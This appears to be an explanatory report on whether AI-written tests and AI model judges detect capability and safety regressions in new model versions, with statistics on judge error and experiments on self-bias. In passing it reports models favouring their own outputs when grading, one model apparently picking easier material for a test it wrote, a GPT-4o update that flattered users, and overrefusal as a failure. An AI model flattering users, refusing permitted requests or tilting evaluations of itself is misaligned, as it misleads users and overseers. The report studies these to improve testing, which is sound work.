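# How reliably AI-written and AI-graded tests detect losses of capability and safety in new model versions

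## How a new model version is tested, and which parts AI now does

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, release new versions every few months. A new version is usually better than the old one at most things and worse at a few. Engineers call a loss of capability or safety from one version of a model or product to the next a regression. The term comes from ordinary software, where fixing one part often breaks another. Models are harder to check than software patches because further training can change almost any behaviour and doesn't produce a list of what changed.

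Developers therefore run a test suite, a fixed set of tasks or prompts with scoring rules, on each version. Such a test is usually called an evaluation, or eval. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh (2026) describes an eval as giving a system tasks, checking its answers or actions, and producing a score. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when a developer calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model did better on a set of tests somebody built.

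Language models now write many of those tests and grade many of the answers. These models often belong to the same family as the model being tested, meaning that one developer made them all and they share training data, methods or ancestry.

### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Developers test most heavily for regressions after a training run produces a candidate model and before its public release.

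Developers first run the candidate model through the test suite. OpenAI's account of how it reviewed ChatGPT models lists datasets on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI calls these evaluations "offline" because no real users take part, and treats the results as a proxy for how useful people will find the model.

Safety tests measure how prone the model is to cause or contribute to harm. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* distinguishes harmful compliance from the opposite failure, overrefusal, where the model refuses or hedges on a request it should have met. A new version that will no longer discuss the normal dose of a common drug has regressed, even if its harm score has improved.

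Staff and outside experts then try the candidate by hand, looking for odd behaviour that no dataset was built to find. What they notice can be hard to act on. The newsletter Interconnects, which summarises OpenAI's list of checks, says it is difficult to pinpoint what is off about a strange model, and that relying on such impressions feels risky.

The developer then runs a trial, or A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, and compares how long people stay and how often they click thumbs up or down. The trial measures real outcomes, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that it takes days or weeks to reach a clear result. It also measures how much users like the new version, which is not quite the same as how good it is. Before one GPT-4o update that turned out to flatter people, offline tests generally looked good and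 the trial users seemed to like it, according to the OpenAI post-mortem that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. After full release, the developer can still find a regression through monitoring and complaints, but by then it has reached all users.

### Capability tests and regression tests

Capability tests measure what a model can do, and regression tests measure whether it still does what it used to do. Anthropic recommends that capability tests start with tasks the system usually fails, so that there is room to improve. Regression tests should have a pass rate near 100%, so that any drop signals a fault. Once the system reliably passes a capability task, that task joins the regression suite.

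A task that the old version always failed cannot reveal a regression, because its score cannot fall. Martin (2026), in *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude*, advises developers not to pick cases just because today's model fails them, since the suite then reflects one model's weak spots instead of what is hard or valuable. Such a suite also leaves out everything the old version did well, which makes it poorly suited to regression testing. Suites that are too easy can miss changes too. Anthropic reports that the code-review startup Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's one-shot coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer tasks. Such tests would presumably miss losses on those tasks as well.

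### Code, model judges and people

A program can grade answers when the right result is definite. It can compare strings, run unit tests on code, or check a database for a flight booking, since an assistant's statement that it booked the flight proves little. Code graders are fast, cheap and repeatable, but very literal. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher at Anthropic then found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After the team fixed the bugs and made the software around the model less restrictive, Opus 4.5 scored 95%.

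String matching can't reliably grade open-ended answers, such as a reply to an angry customer or a research summary. For these, a developer can use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs or its own. A model judge can handle free text, but its verdict can change from one run to the next, and developers have to calibrate it against human graders. Human grading is the standard, but it is slow and expensive, and graders don't always agree. Anthropic advises using code where possible, models where necessary, and people sparingly as a further check. Descript, which makes video-editing software, started with manual grading, then moved to model judges with criteria from its product team. People recalibrate the judges periodically, and the company runs separate test suites for quality and for regressions.

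A model acting as judge can score a single answer or pick the better of two. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) adds a third form, ranking a whole list. The developer may also supply a reference answer, which can greatly reduce errors. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 graded answers to ten mathematics questions and accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. When its prompt included a solution that it had worked out separately beforehand, it failed in 3 of 20. The developer can also give the judge a rubric, which breaks quality into separate criteria. Martin wants each criterion written as a claim that the judge can check, rather than scored from 1 to 5.

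Whether the judge scores answers one at a time or compares them directly affects what a test of two versions can show. Single scores may miss subtle differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to fluctuate if the judge model changes. Scores can therefore change when a developer upgrades the judge between releases, even if the graded model stays the same. Direct comparison works better for small differences. In the workflow that Martin describes, the judge sees the new answer and the baseline answer unlabeled and in random order. But Li and colleagues point out that a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it sees both. Direct comparisons can also be inconsistent with each other, since a judge that prefers A to B and B to C will not always prefer A to C.

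### Where AI enters

In an invented example, a housing association runs a chat assistant that handles repair requests. When a tenant reports water coming through the ceiling, the assistant should find the tenancy, book a plumber and, if the water is near a light fitting, tell the tenant to switch off the electricity. The developer of the underlying model has released a new version, and the association wants to know whether the assistant still works with it.

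The test needs opening messages from tenants, and a model can draft forty of them in about a minute. A model can also play the tenant when the assistant asks questions, such as which room is wet. One plays the user in this way in τ²-Bench, a public test set in domains such as airline booking. Models can then turn the association's policy into a rubric, with items such as "gives a date for the visit" and "warns about electricity where water is near a fitting", and judge each transcript against it. Only the check that a booking exists in the database is plainly work for ordinary code.

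The tested model, or others in its family, could technically fill all four roles. Anthropic's tools for outside developers are a partial example. *Test plugins with evals* covers testing add-ons for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude reads the add-on, asks its author what a good result looks like, proposes the prompts, designs the graders and tries them out. Claude then takes the test, and if the grader is a rubric, a second model applies it. One stated purpose is to catch regressions when a new model ships.

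The company's advice on grading is more cautious. Martin says the judge should not be the model under test, which still allows a model from the same family. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance is stricter and lists "circular" judging, where a model grades itself or a related model, among the common faults of evaluations. Both warnings concern the judge, but using a related model to write the prompts or the rubric could do as much damage. If the whole family tends to overlook a point, that point would be missing from both the answers and the grading criteria.

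Anthropic compares the layers of testing to slices of Swiss cheese, where a failure that slips through a hole in one slice meets the next. This works as long as the layers miss different failures. Using one model family for every role could make them miss the same ones, though experiments are needed to show how much this happens in practice.

### How the practice grew

Model-written tests became prominent in 2022, when Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. One of its datasets has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on sixteen topics, such as a model's inclination to seek wealth. Language models wrote roughly two thirds of the questions, and crowd workers spot-checked the results. Model-written tests were appealing because they were quick to produce. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that models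 could generate an evaluation in minutes, while people took days or months, although people still had to verify the questions.

A 2024 re-examination of that dataset, *Improving model-written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, showed that results could depend heavily on whether a person or a model wrote the questions. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, though both sets were supposed to test the same trait. The human-written questions were not necessarily right, since both sets had faults and a model judge from another family rated the human-written ones lower on average (7.2 against 8.1 out of 10). When the researchers regenerated the questions with a newer model, the gap between the human-written and model-written sets shrank to two or three percentage points, but only after they had prompted the model with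 the topics of the human-written questions.

Zheng and colleagues ran the first large study of model judges. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers that six models gave to 80 two-part questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human judges in 85% of cases, and the humans agreed with one another in 81%. The often-repeated figure of "over 80%" agreement comes from these results. When ties were counted, GPT-4 agreed with the humans in 66% of cases.

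The study's agreement rates for closely matched models matter more for regression testing, because successive versions of one model are often closely matched. Agreement was only about 70% for such pairs, where tossing a coin would give 50%, and close to 100% when one model was far better than the other. The study also largely left safety out. Its judges are now several generations old, so the numbers are a poor guide to a judge of 2026, but the pattern is worth keeping in mind.

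By 2026 this way of testing is standard advice, at least from Anthropic. An undated Anthropic developer guide recommends many automatically graded questions over a few graded by hand. The newer tool that Martin presents has Claude build the whole evaluation, pausing for approval at set points. Its test cases come first from real conversations, then from bug reports, then from five to ten examples written by hand, and last from Claude, which generates them from the application's code.

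How well that order works in practice is less clear. Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, describes trying the tool with a colleague on transcripts from an apartment-leasing assistant. Before they had reviewed any of the conversations, Claude proposed several possible failures and asked them to choose one to test, so they could not tell whether the failure was real or worth testing.

These guides show what one developer recommends and builds into its products, but not how many teams follow its advice. The closest thing to a count is an older, narrower estimate in *Improving model-written evals for AI safety benchmarking* that 45% of the AI safety benchmarks in one public database contained model-written items.

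### Three ways a regression escapes

Suppose the housing association's new version warns tenants about electricity less often than the old one did. The association can miss this loss if its tests don't cover it. If none of the forty messages mentions a light fitting, or the rubric has no line about electricity, the suite will show no loss even if every verdict is correct. Something similar happened at Anthropic with BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its models scored 0, the mark for no bias, but they were not answering the questions at all. The team was optimistic about the scores until one of the test's developers asked whether the models were answering.

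A grader can also pass a bad answer even when the test covers the change. For example, a message describes water dripping past a lamp, and the rubric requires a warning. The new version writes "please take care around the wet area", and the grader accepts this as the warning, although it doesn't mention the electrical hazard. In a safety test, a false acceptance like this means a missed harm.

Even when the tests and the grader are both sound, noise can hide a real difference between versions. Suppose the old version gives the warning in 95% of relevant conversations and the new one in 90%, so that failures have doubled. With 100 separate conversations for each version, the standard error of the difference is √(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.90 × 0.10/100), or about 3.7 percentage points. The 5-point fall is then only 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 1,000 conversations each,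 the standard error is about 1.2 points, and the same fall is easy to distinguish from chance. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and 1,000 for simpler single-turn ones, so a suite can meet the lower figure and still miss a doubling of failures.

A model's output also varies from run to run on the same prompt. Anthropic's add-on tests run each case three times, and by default a case passes only if every check succeeds in all three runs. A case that the system handles correctly on 95% of runs will pass about 86% of the time. In a suite of forty such cases, five or six would fail on average even if the model had not changed.

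These problems need different fixes. Running more conversations of the same kind reduces the noise, but it doesn't add a criterion missing from the rubric or correct the judge's errors. If the judge counts a vague caution as a warning, grading ten thousand transcripts will produce the same wrong result with a smaller margin of error.

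## What the mathematics says about a judge that makes mistakes

Suppose the housing association's old assistant handles 80% of repair conversations correctly and the new one handles 75%. These are the true pass rates, which a faultless grader would find by reading every conversation. A model judge's pass rates will usually differ from these, and two numbers determine by how much. The true acceptance rate (TPR) is the share of good conversations that the judge passes, and the false acceptance rate (FPR) is the share of bad conversations that it passes. Developers estimate both by comparing the judge's verdicts with reference labels, which come from people or executed tests and can also be wrong.

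If p is the true pass rate, the judge passes a share TPR of the good conversations and a share FPR of the remaining 1 − p. Its reported pass rate, q, is therefore

q = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p) = FPR + J·p, where J = TPR − FPR.

J, called the Youden index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes good and bad answers equally often. When J is 0, the reported score equals FPR however well the model does.

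A judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.30 has a J of 0.65. The measured pass rate for the old version is then 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.80, or 82%. That is only two points too high, although the judge passes nearly a third of all bad conversations, because its two kinds of mistake partly cancel. In every 100 conversations, it passes six bad ones and fails four good ones.

### Equal error rates shrink a difference

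If the judge has the same error rates on the new version, it reports 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.75, or 78.75%. The true fall of 5 points appears as a fall of 3.25 points. Both scores include FPR, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves J times the true difference. Statisticians call this kind of shrinkage "attenuation". The reported change still has the right sign as long as J is above 0.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge overstates every true pass rate below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR) and understates every rate above it. For this judge, that threshold is about 86%. It overstates the old version's pass rate by 2 points and the new version's by 3.75, because the worse version produces more bad conversations for the judge to accept by mistake. The measured drop is therefore 1.75 points smaller than the true one.

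J averaged over the whole suite can be misleading, because both versions pass or both fail most tasks, and those tasks contribute nothing to the comparison. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that if a judge treats the two versions alike on every task, the reported difference depends only on J for the tasks whose outcome changed. If those are borderline tasks where J is 0.40, the 5-point fall is reported as 2 points.

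Such a judge can even report a loss as a gain. Suppose the new version fails 15% of tasks that the old one passed, and passes 10% that the old one failed, a net loss of five percentage points. If J is 0.5 on the lost tasks and 0.8 on the gained ones, the judge reports 0.10 × 0.8 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.005, a gain of half a percentage point. This happens because the judge detects the gains more reliably than the losses, even though it favors neither version on any task.

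### Error rates that change with the version

A judge's error rates can also differ between versions on the same tasks, which is called version-dependent error or, in statistics, differential error. For example, the new assistant might phrase its vague cautions more fluently, so that the judge accepts 45% of bad conversations instead of 30%. With TPR still at 0.95, J for the new version is 0.50, and the judge reports 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.75, or 82.5%. The developer sees a half-point improvement, although the true change was a 5-point regression.

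Li separates this effect from attenuation. Write D for the true difference (new minus old), J_old for the judge's Youden index on the old version, p_new for the new version's true pass rate, and ΔTPR and ΔFPR for the changes in the two acceptance rates. Subtracting the old score from the new one and rearranging gives

reported difference = J_old·D + δ, where δ = ΔTPR·p_new + ΔFPR·(1 − p_new).

The first term is the true change, shrunk as before. The second, δ, is the share of extra passes that the new version collects only because the judge's error rates have moved. It counts the extra passes among good answers and among bad ones, each weighted by how common those answers are. The error in the comparison, meaning the reported difference minus the true one, is then

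error = δ − (1 − J_old)·D.

In the example, δ is 0.15 × 0.25, or 3.75 points, and attenuation adds 0.35 × 5, or 1.75 points. Together they account for the 5.5 points between a true fall of 5 and a reported gain of 0.5. Attenuation is proportional to the true difference, so it is negligible when two versions are close. Close versions are the dangerous case because δ doesn't have to shrink with the true difference.

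The reported change has the wrong sign when δ has the opposite sign to D and is larger in magnitude than J_old times D, which here is 3.25 points. A rise in FPR from 0.30 to 0.43 is just enough to hide the fall. A much smaller rise in TPR, from 0.95 to a little over 0.99, has the same effect because TPR applies to the three quarters of the new version's conversations that are good. So a regression could disappear from the reported scores merely because the new version writes tidier answers and the judge stops failing good ones. The difference between the two rates is greater when pass rates are higher. To hide a fall from 95% to 90%, FPR would have to rise by more than 32 points, but TPR by less than 4.

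Agreement with human raters, the figure most often quoted in a judge's favour, reveals little about these problems. The judge in the example agrees with the reference labels on 90% of the old version's conversations and 85% of the new one's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that a judge with agreement rate r can have a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the correct order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 90% agreement that is 20 points, and reliably detecting a 5-point fall would require agreement above 97.5%. These figures assume the worst case, in which all of the judge's mistakes raise one model's score and lower the other's. Real judges may be far from this case, but the agreement rate can't show whether they are.

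Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which the judge ranks the versions in exactly the reverse order. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the judge's own answers are the marking key. The judge is right on 70 questions. The old version is right on those 70 and ten more, and the new version is right on the same 70 and five more. Wherever a version is wrong, the judge is wrong too, and their answers match because there are only two options. The old version therefore matches the key on 70 + 20 = 90 questions and the new one on 70 + 25 = 95. The old version is more accurate but scores lower, because a version loses a mark each time it is right and the judge is wrong.

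The proof assumes that each question has two possible answers and that the judge is never right where the models are wrong. If these assumptions hold only roughly, the distortion is smaller but still present. Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, to grade the ten best models on one leaderboard, and the ranking changed substantially.

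| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 75% | −5 points |
| Judge with FPR 0.30 on both | 82% | 78.75% | −3.25 points |
| Judge with FPR 0.45 on the new version | 82% | 82.5% | +0.5 points |

### How many items a comparison needs

So far the figures assume unlimited test items. With a finite sample, chance moves both scores, and the developer has to decide how much risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptable. A common choice is a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance (called 80% power) of detecting the real one. With separate samples for the two versions, the number of items needed for each is

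n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / D².

A perfect grader needs about 1,090 items per version to detect a fall from 80% to 75%. For the judge with J = 0.65 and equal error rates, the calculation uses the reported scores instead of the true ones, and D shrinks from 5 points to 3.25. The test then needs about 2,340 items per version. Because n depends on the square of the difference, even moderate attenuation substantially increases the number of items needed.

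Running both versions on the same items usually reduces these numbers. Some repair requests are easy for any assistant and others are hard for all of them, so with separate samples one version may happen to draw more of the hard ones. With shared items, that luck affects both versions and cancels in the difference, leaving only the items on which their outcomes differ. If d is the share of such items, the bracket in the formula becomes d − D². If the two versions' successes were unrelated, they would differ on 35% of items here, and pairing would gain nothing. If they differ on 25% of items, a test with a perfect grader needs about 780 shared items, and if they differ on 10%, it needs about 310.

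| Design | Perfect grader | Judge with J = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate items, number per version | 1,090 | 2,340 |
| Same items, outcomes differ on 25% | 780 | 2,030 |
| Same items, outcomes differ on 10% | 310 | 1,560 |

Pairing helps much less with the judge. The figures in the judge's column rest on the assumption that its mistakes on the two versions' answers to the same item are unrelated, so the mistakes add noise even where both versions did equally well. If some items are hard to judge whichever version answers them, the mistakes will tend to coincide and the figures in that column will be lower.

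Collecting more model verdicts does not change δ, even though they are cheap enough for a developer to collect 2,340 of them. In the case where FPR rises to 0.45, a test with 1,000 separate items per version would give a 95% interval of roughly −2.9 to +3.9 points around the reported half-point gain, which excludes the true change of −5 points.

The same bias can make two versions with the same true pass rate appear different. If both versions truly pass 75% of conversations and FPR is 0.30 for one and 0.45 for the other, an ordinary significance test with 2,000 items each would show a significant difference about 85% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated many such situations. For scores on a rating scale, false findings were most common when agreement between judge and humans was around 0.80 to 0.90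 on standard measures, a range usually described as "almost perfect". This is probably because such a judge has little random noise, so even a small systematic bias can produce a statistically significant difference. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement lowered the risk, but one simulated judge with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.81 still gave false findings about 37% of the time.

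### Borrowing the old version's error rates

If TPR and FPR are known, a developer can turn the first formula round and recover the true pass rate:

p = (q − FPR) / J.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the judge with equal error rates, it turns 82% back into 80% and 78.75% back into 75%. Lee and colleagues recommend it for model judges and give a confidence interval that also allows for uncertainty in the estimated error rates. In their simulations with 200 human-labelled examples, that interval contained the true pass rate about 95% of the time, while the usual interval around the raw judge score almost never did.

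The correction doesn't require the labelled examples to contain the same proportion of good answers as the test. In regression testing, a developer could therefore label the old version's answers once, work out TPR and FPR, and reuse them for every later release, provided the judge's error rates stayed the same. Lee and colleagues state that the judge's pass rate for good answers must be the same in both sets, and so must its pass rate for bad answers. They justify this assumption by the common practice of using the same judge and prompt throughout. But a new version gives different answers, so the error rates can change even if the judge and prompt don't.

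Correcting the new version's 82.5% with the old error rates gives (0.825 − 0.30)/0.65, or about 80.8%. That is closer to the new version's true score, though still nearly 6 points too high. But the correction makes the comparison between versions worse, because the corrected scores show a rise from 80% to 80.8%, which is wrong by about 5.8 points, while the change in the raw scores was wrong by 5.5. Li proves that, in general, borrowed error rates remove attenuation completely but leave an error of δ/J_old. When J_old is 0.65, dividing by it magnifies δ, the version-dependent part, by about half.

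When changes in the judge's error rates partly conceal a true fall, the two error formulas show that using borrowed rates brings the comparison closer to the truth as long as the raw scores still show a fall, but enlarges the false gain if they show a gain.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that no method that uses one set of error rates for two models can avoid this. Any such method has to divide the difference in judged scores by J to undo the shrinkage, and the division also enlarges every mismatch. It enlarges sampling noise too, because the variance of the comparison contains a factor of 1/J².

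Fiedler's example with real data compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and was poor at telling right from wrong, with a J of 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. Its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with Qwen's error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19. Correcting each model with its own error rates gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which includes the true difference but is too wide to show which model is better. These are small models from different developers and the judge was exceptionally weak, so the example doesn't indicate how large the errors would be for a typical release. It shows that a corrected score with a proper-looking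 interval can be further from the truth than the raw score.

Fiedler suggests checking whether J differs between the models before sharing error rates. This check would have detected the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the two values of J were 0.40 and 0.52, a gap that chance could explain. The models' true scores on the mathematics questions were within 0.3 points of each other, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The check also requires labelled answers from the new model, and sharing error rates was supposed to remove the need for those labels.

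### Labelling the new version's own answers

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced another approach, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. It makes no attempt to describe the judge's errors by type. People label a small random sample of the answers under test, the judge grades those and a much larger number besides, and the estimate is

judge's pass rate on the large set + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) on the labelled sample,

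with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For the new assistant the judge passes 82.5% of the large set. In the labelled sample, staff would on average pass 7.5 points fewer conversations than the judge does, and adding −7.5 brings the estimate back to 75%. Nobody needs to know why the judge is too lenient, or that its leniency is new.

The method works because the labels are for a random sample of the current outputs. Lee and colleagues regard this requirement as a limitation, since labels from a set with a different pass rate would bias the result. For regression testing it is more like a safeguard, because it rules out reusing the previous version's labels. Comparing two versions requires reference labels for both versions' current answers to the same random sample of tasks, a design called a paired audit. Its estimate is right on average no matter how the judge's errors differ between versions,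 as long as the reference labels are correct. If the human graders also mistake a vague caution for a warning, the correction will reproduce their mistake.

A poor judge can make the basic version of this estimate noisier than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ addresses this by giving the judge's verdicts a weight, near 1 if they follow the human verdicts closely and near 0 if they don't. If there are 200 human labels for the old assistant and unlimited judge verdicts, the labels alone give a 95% margin of about 5.5 points either way, and PPI++ reduces it to about 4.1. The Rogan–Gladen correction, with error rates estimated from the same 200 labels, has a margin of about 6.0. This is worse than ignoring the judge because the correction uses the labels only to measure the judge, not as direct evidence about the assistant.

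Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone. If the judge recognises good and bad answers equally well, J must be at least 0.71 for a model that passes half the time, and higher for any other pass rate. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of model answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, where the judging is easier.

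When there are very few labels, it can make sense to accept some bias in return for less noise. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given labelled data from the model being tested. Their basic method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% against comparable methods, and a version that handled the judge's confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to about 30%. A developer who took the range from the previous release instead would bring back the assumption that caused the problem in Fiedler's example.

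Arawjo has put prediction-powered versions of nine common statistical tests into a free software package called evalstats. In one demonstration with simulated data, a student adds plain-writing rules to an assistant and uses a judge to score 60 answers with and without them on a 25-point scale. The rules improve quality by 1.5 points, but they also shorten the answers, and the judge gives longer answers higher scores. The judge's raw scores show a difference of −0.08, even though its agreement with the human labels is 0.83, which most people would find reassuring. With 15 human labels for each condition, the corrected difference is +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

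Two of Arawjo's rules are easy to break by accident. People must label a random sample of answers, not the ones that look interesting, and nobody may adjust the judge's prompt after looking at the labelled answers, since the judge would then look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere. Arawjo advises at least 30 labels per version, and the software does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15. The method needs these minimums to work properly, but detecting a small regression may require far more labels.

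### How many labels a judge can save

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the reference labels. With unlimited judge verdicts, each human label does the work of 1/(1 − ρ²) labels. For yes-or-no verdicts

ρ² = J²·p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)].

For the old assistant, ρ² is about 0.46, so 100 labels combined with the judge are as informative as about 185 labels without it. For the new assistant, where the judge's FPR is 0.45, ρ² falls to 0.32 and 100 labels are as informative as about 148. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge starts to be worth the effort at a ρ² of about 0.4 and isn't worth using below 0.2.

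Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's agreement with the reference labels is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own true score. In that case, the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it supplies.

If a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, a judge that makes 100 mistakes in grading them can be more or less useful depending on which mistakes it makes. If it fails 100 good answers and makes no other mistakes, each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. If it fails 50 good answers and passes 50 bad ones, only half of the answers it fails are really bad, and each label is worth about 1.25. If it passes everything, it still agrees with the reference labels 90% of the time, but it saves no human labels. When a model rarely fails, a judge that errs as often as the model does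 is poor at finding the failures.

The theorem covers yes-or-no scores, labels chosen uniformly at random, and methods that are right on average and ignore the content of the questions. It also treats the judge's agreement rate and the model's score as comparable measures of ability, which is reasonable only if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. Checking whether the assistant gave a date for the plumber's visit is much easier than handling the conversation, so a judge may save more there. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that make fewer mistakes than the model. If the judge makes half as many, the ceiling rises from two to four. The judge in the worked example makes exactly half as many mistakes as the old assistant, yet its labels are worth only 1.85 each, so the actual gain can be well below the ceiling.

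The paper's experiments agree with the theorem. On MMLU and the chat test MT-Bench, with yes-or-no verdicts, the best possible saving was below a factor of two in every case except when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead increased the saving a little. The models are old now, but the theorem is about how the judge compares with the model it grades, so it applies again whenever a new release is better than the available judges.

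Comparing versions is harder still, because the correlation that matters is between differences in the judge's verdicts and differences in true outcomes, and two close versions have few true differences. Li shows that, under simplifying assumptions, a judge helps less as the two versions' outcomes become more alike, unless its mistakes on the two versions are equally alike. With the J = 0.65 judge and equal, unrelated errors, each labelled pair is worth about 1.6 labelled pairs without a judge when outcomes differ on 25% of tasks, and about 1.25 when they differ on 10%.

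Li uses this to calculate how many labels a developer needs to detect a 5-point gap between versions whose outcomes differ on 25% of tasks. Without a judge, the developer needs reference labels for 778 pairs of answers. A judge whose paired correlation is 0.46 reduces that to 613. If the developer cares only about a fixed pool of 300 tasks, and not about future tasks like them, the numbers fall to 217 and 202, because labelling most of a small pool leaves few outcomes to estimate. Many suites have fewer than 613 tasks, so a 5-point regression on future tasks may be undetectable at the usual standard, with or without a judge.

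### What the formulas leave open

All of these results take the judge's error rates as given. They show how far those rates must move to hide a regression, but not whether any real judge's rates move that much between releases. Li's measurements on coding and customer-service agents suggest that such shifts occur, but their size must be measured separately for each judge and task.

Some teams periodically have the judge re-grade a fixed set of old, labelled answers. This can reveal judge drift, meaning changes in scores that come from the judge and not from the model it grades. But only labels on the new version's answers can show whether those answers are easy or hard for the judge to assess, because re-grading the old ones would give the same result either way.

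## Experiments on tests written by AI models

A model that writes a test suite may score higher on it than its ability warrants. This test-writer bias arises before grading starts, so the formulas for judge error don't account for it. It could occur wherever developers follow Anthropic's documentation, which suggests having Claude generate more test cases from an initial set of examples.

### One model as writer, test-taker and grader

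*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the bias in machine translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, which come from three developers, each wrote 200 source texts per language direction, and all three translated every text. The main results are for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which these models know much less well than English. In one condition, each model only wrote the texts, and a separate scoring model, MetricX-QE, graded the translations. In another, the model that wrote the texts also graded the translations.

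The researchers ranked the three translations of each text, with 1 as the best rank, and defined

self-bias = a model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests.

A negative self-bias means that the model does better on its own test. Gemini's average rank was 1.222 on the test it wrote and graded. On the tests from GPT and Claude, its average ranks were 1.509 and 1.457, which average 1.483, so its self-bias was −0.261.

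| Average self-bias, translation into English | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Model writes the texts and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

When each model both wrote and graded a test, it came first on its own test, so someone choosing a translator would pick a different model depending on which of the three tests they used. Grading added little to GPT's bias toward itself but made Claude's nearly six times as large, because models also tend to prefer their own outputs when grading.

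Gemini had no self-bias on Kurdish (+0.005). The researchers suggest that the models know Kurdish better than the other three languages, and that Gemini's Kurdish texts were therefore more varied and less distinctive. This can be only part of the explanation, because GPT and Claude still favoured themselves on Kurdish (−0.150 and −0.425).

The bias was much weaker when the source texts were in English. For translation from English into Bemba and Aymara, no model's self-bias was larger than 0.15 in either direction. In a similar experiment with chat prompts, self-bias for Gemini and Claude was near zero in English and Korean, but −0.385 and −0.180 respectively in Bemba. GPT's was about −0.2 in all three languages. The figures in the table are therefore probably too pessimistic for a company that tests an English-speaking assistant, though GPT's results are a reason not to assume the bias is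 zero.

The study includes no human judgments of these translations. It uses the tests from the two rival models as the neutral standard, although those tests may also be biased.

### Avoiding hard tasks and writing in a familiar style

A model that writes its own test can gain an advantage by avoiding tasks it can't do or by writing in a style it handles well. In the main experiment, each model wrote both the source texts and their reference translations, which could have led it to choose sentences it could translate. Xu and colleagues tested this by having the models write only the source texts. On Bemba, Gemini's error score fell from 8.49 when it wrote only the source texts to 2.73 when it also wrote the references, so it apparently chose much easier material when it had to translate it. The scores fell far less for GPT (5.33 to 4.76) and Claude (4.07 to 3.89).

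Avoidance cannot fully explain the bias, because the bias remained when the models wrote only the source texts. On Bemba it was −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT and −0.763 for Claude. For GPT and Claude, the bias was slightly larger than when they also wrote the references.

The researchers attribute the rest to a lack of variety. Their prompts varied the topic, length and style, but each model's texts on different topics were still more similar to one another than to the other models' texts. On a scale of 0 to 100 for shared character sequences, GPT's Bemba texts scored about 38 against one another and 32 against the other models' texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Bemba and Aymara broke down into repetition. One Aymara passage about mobile phones repeats a single word dozens of times, but Gemini translated it into a clean English sentence.

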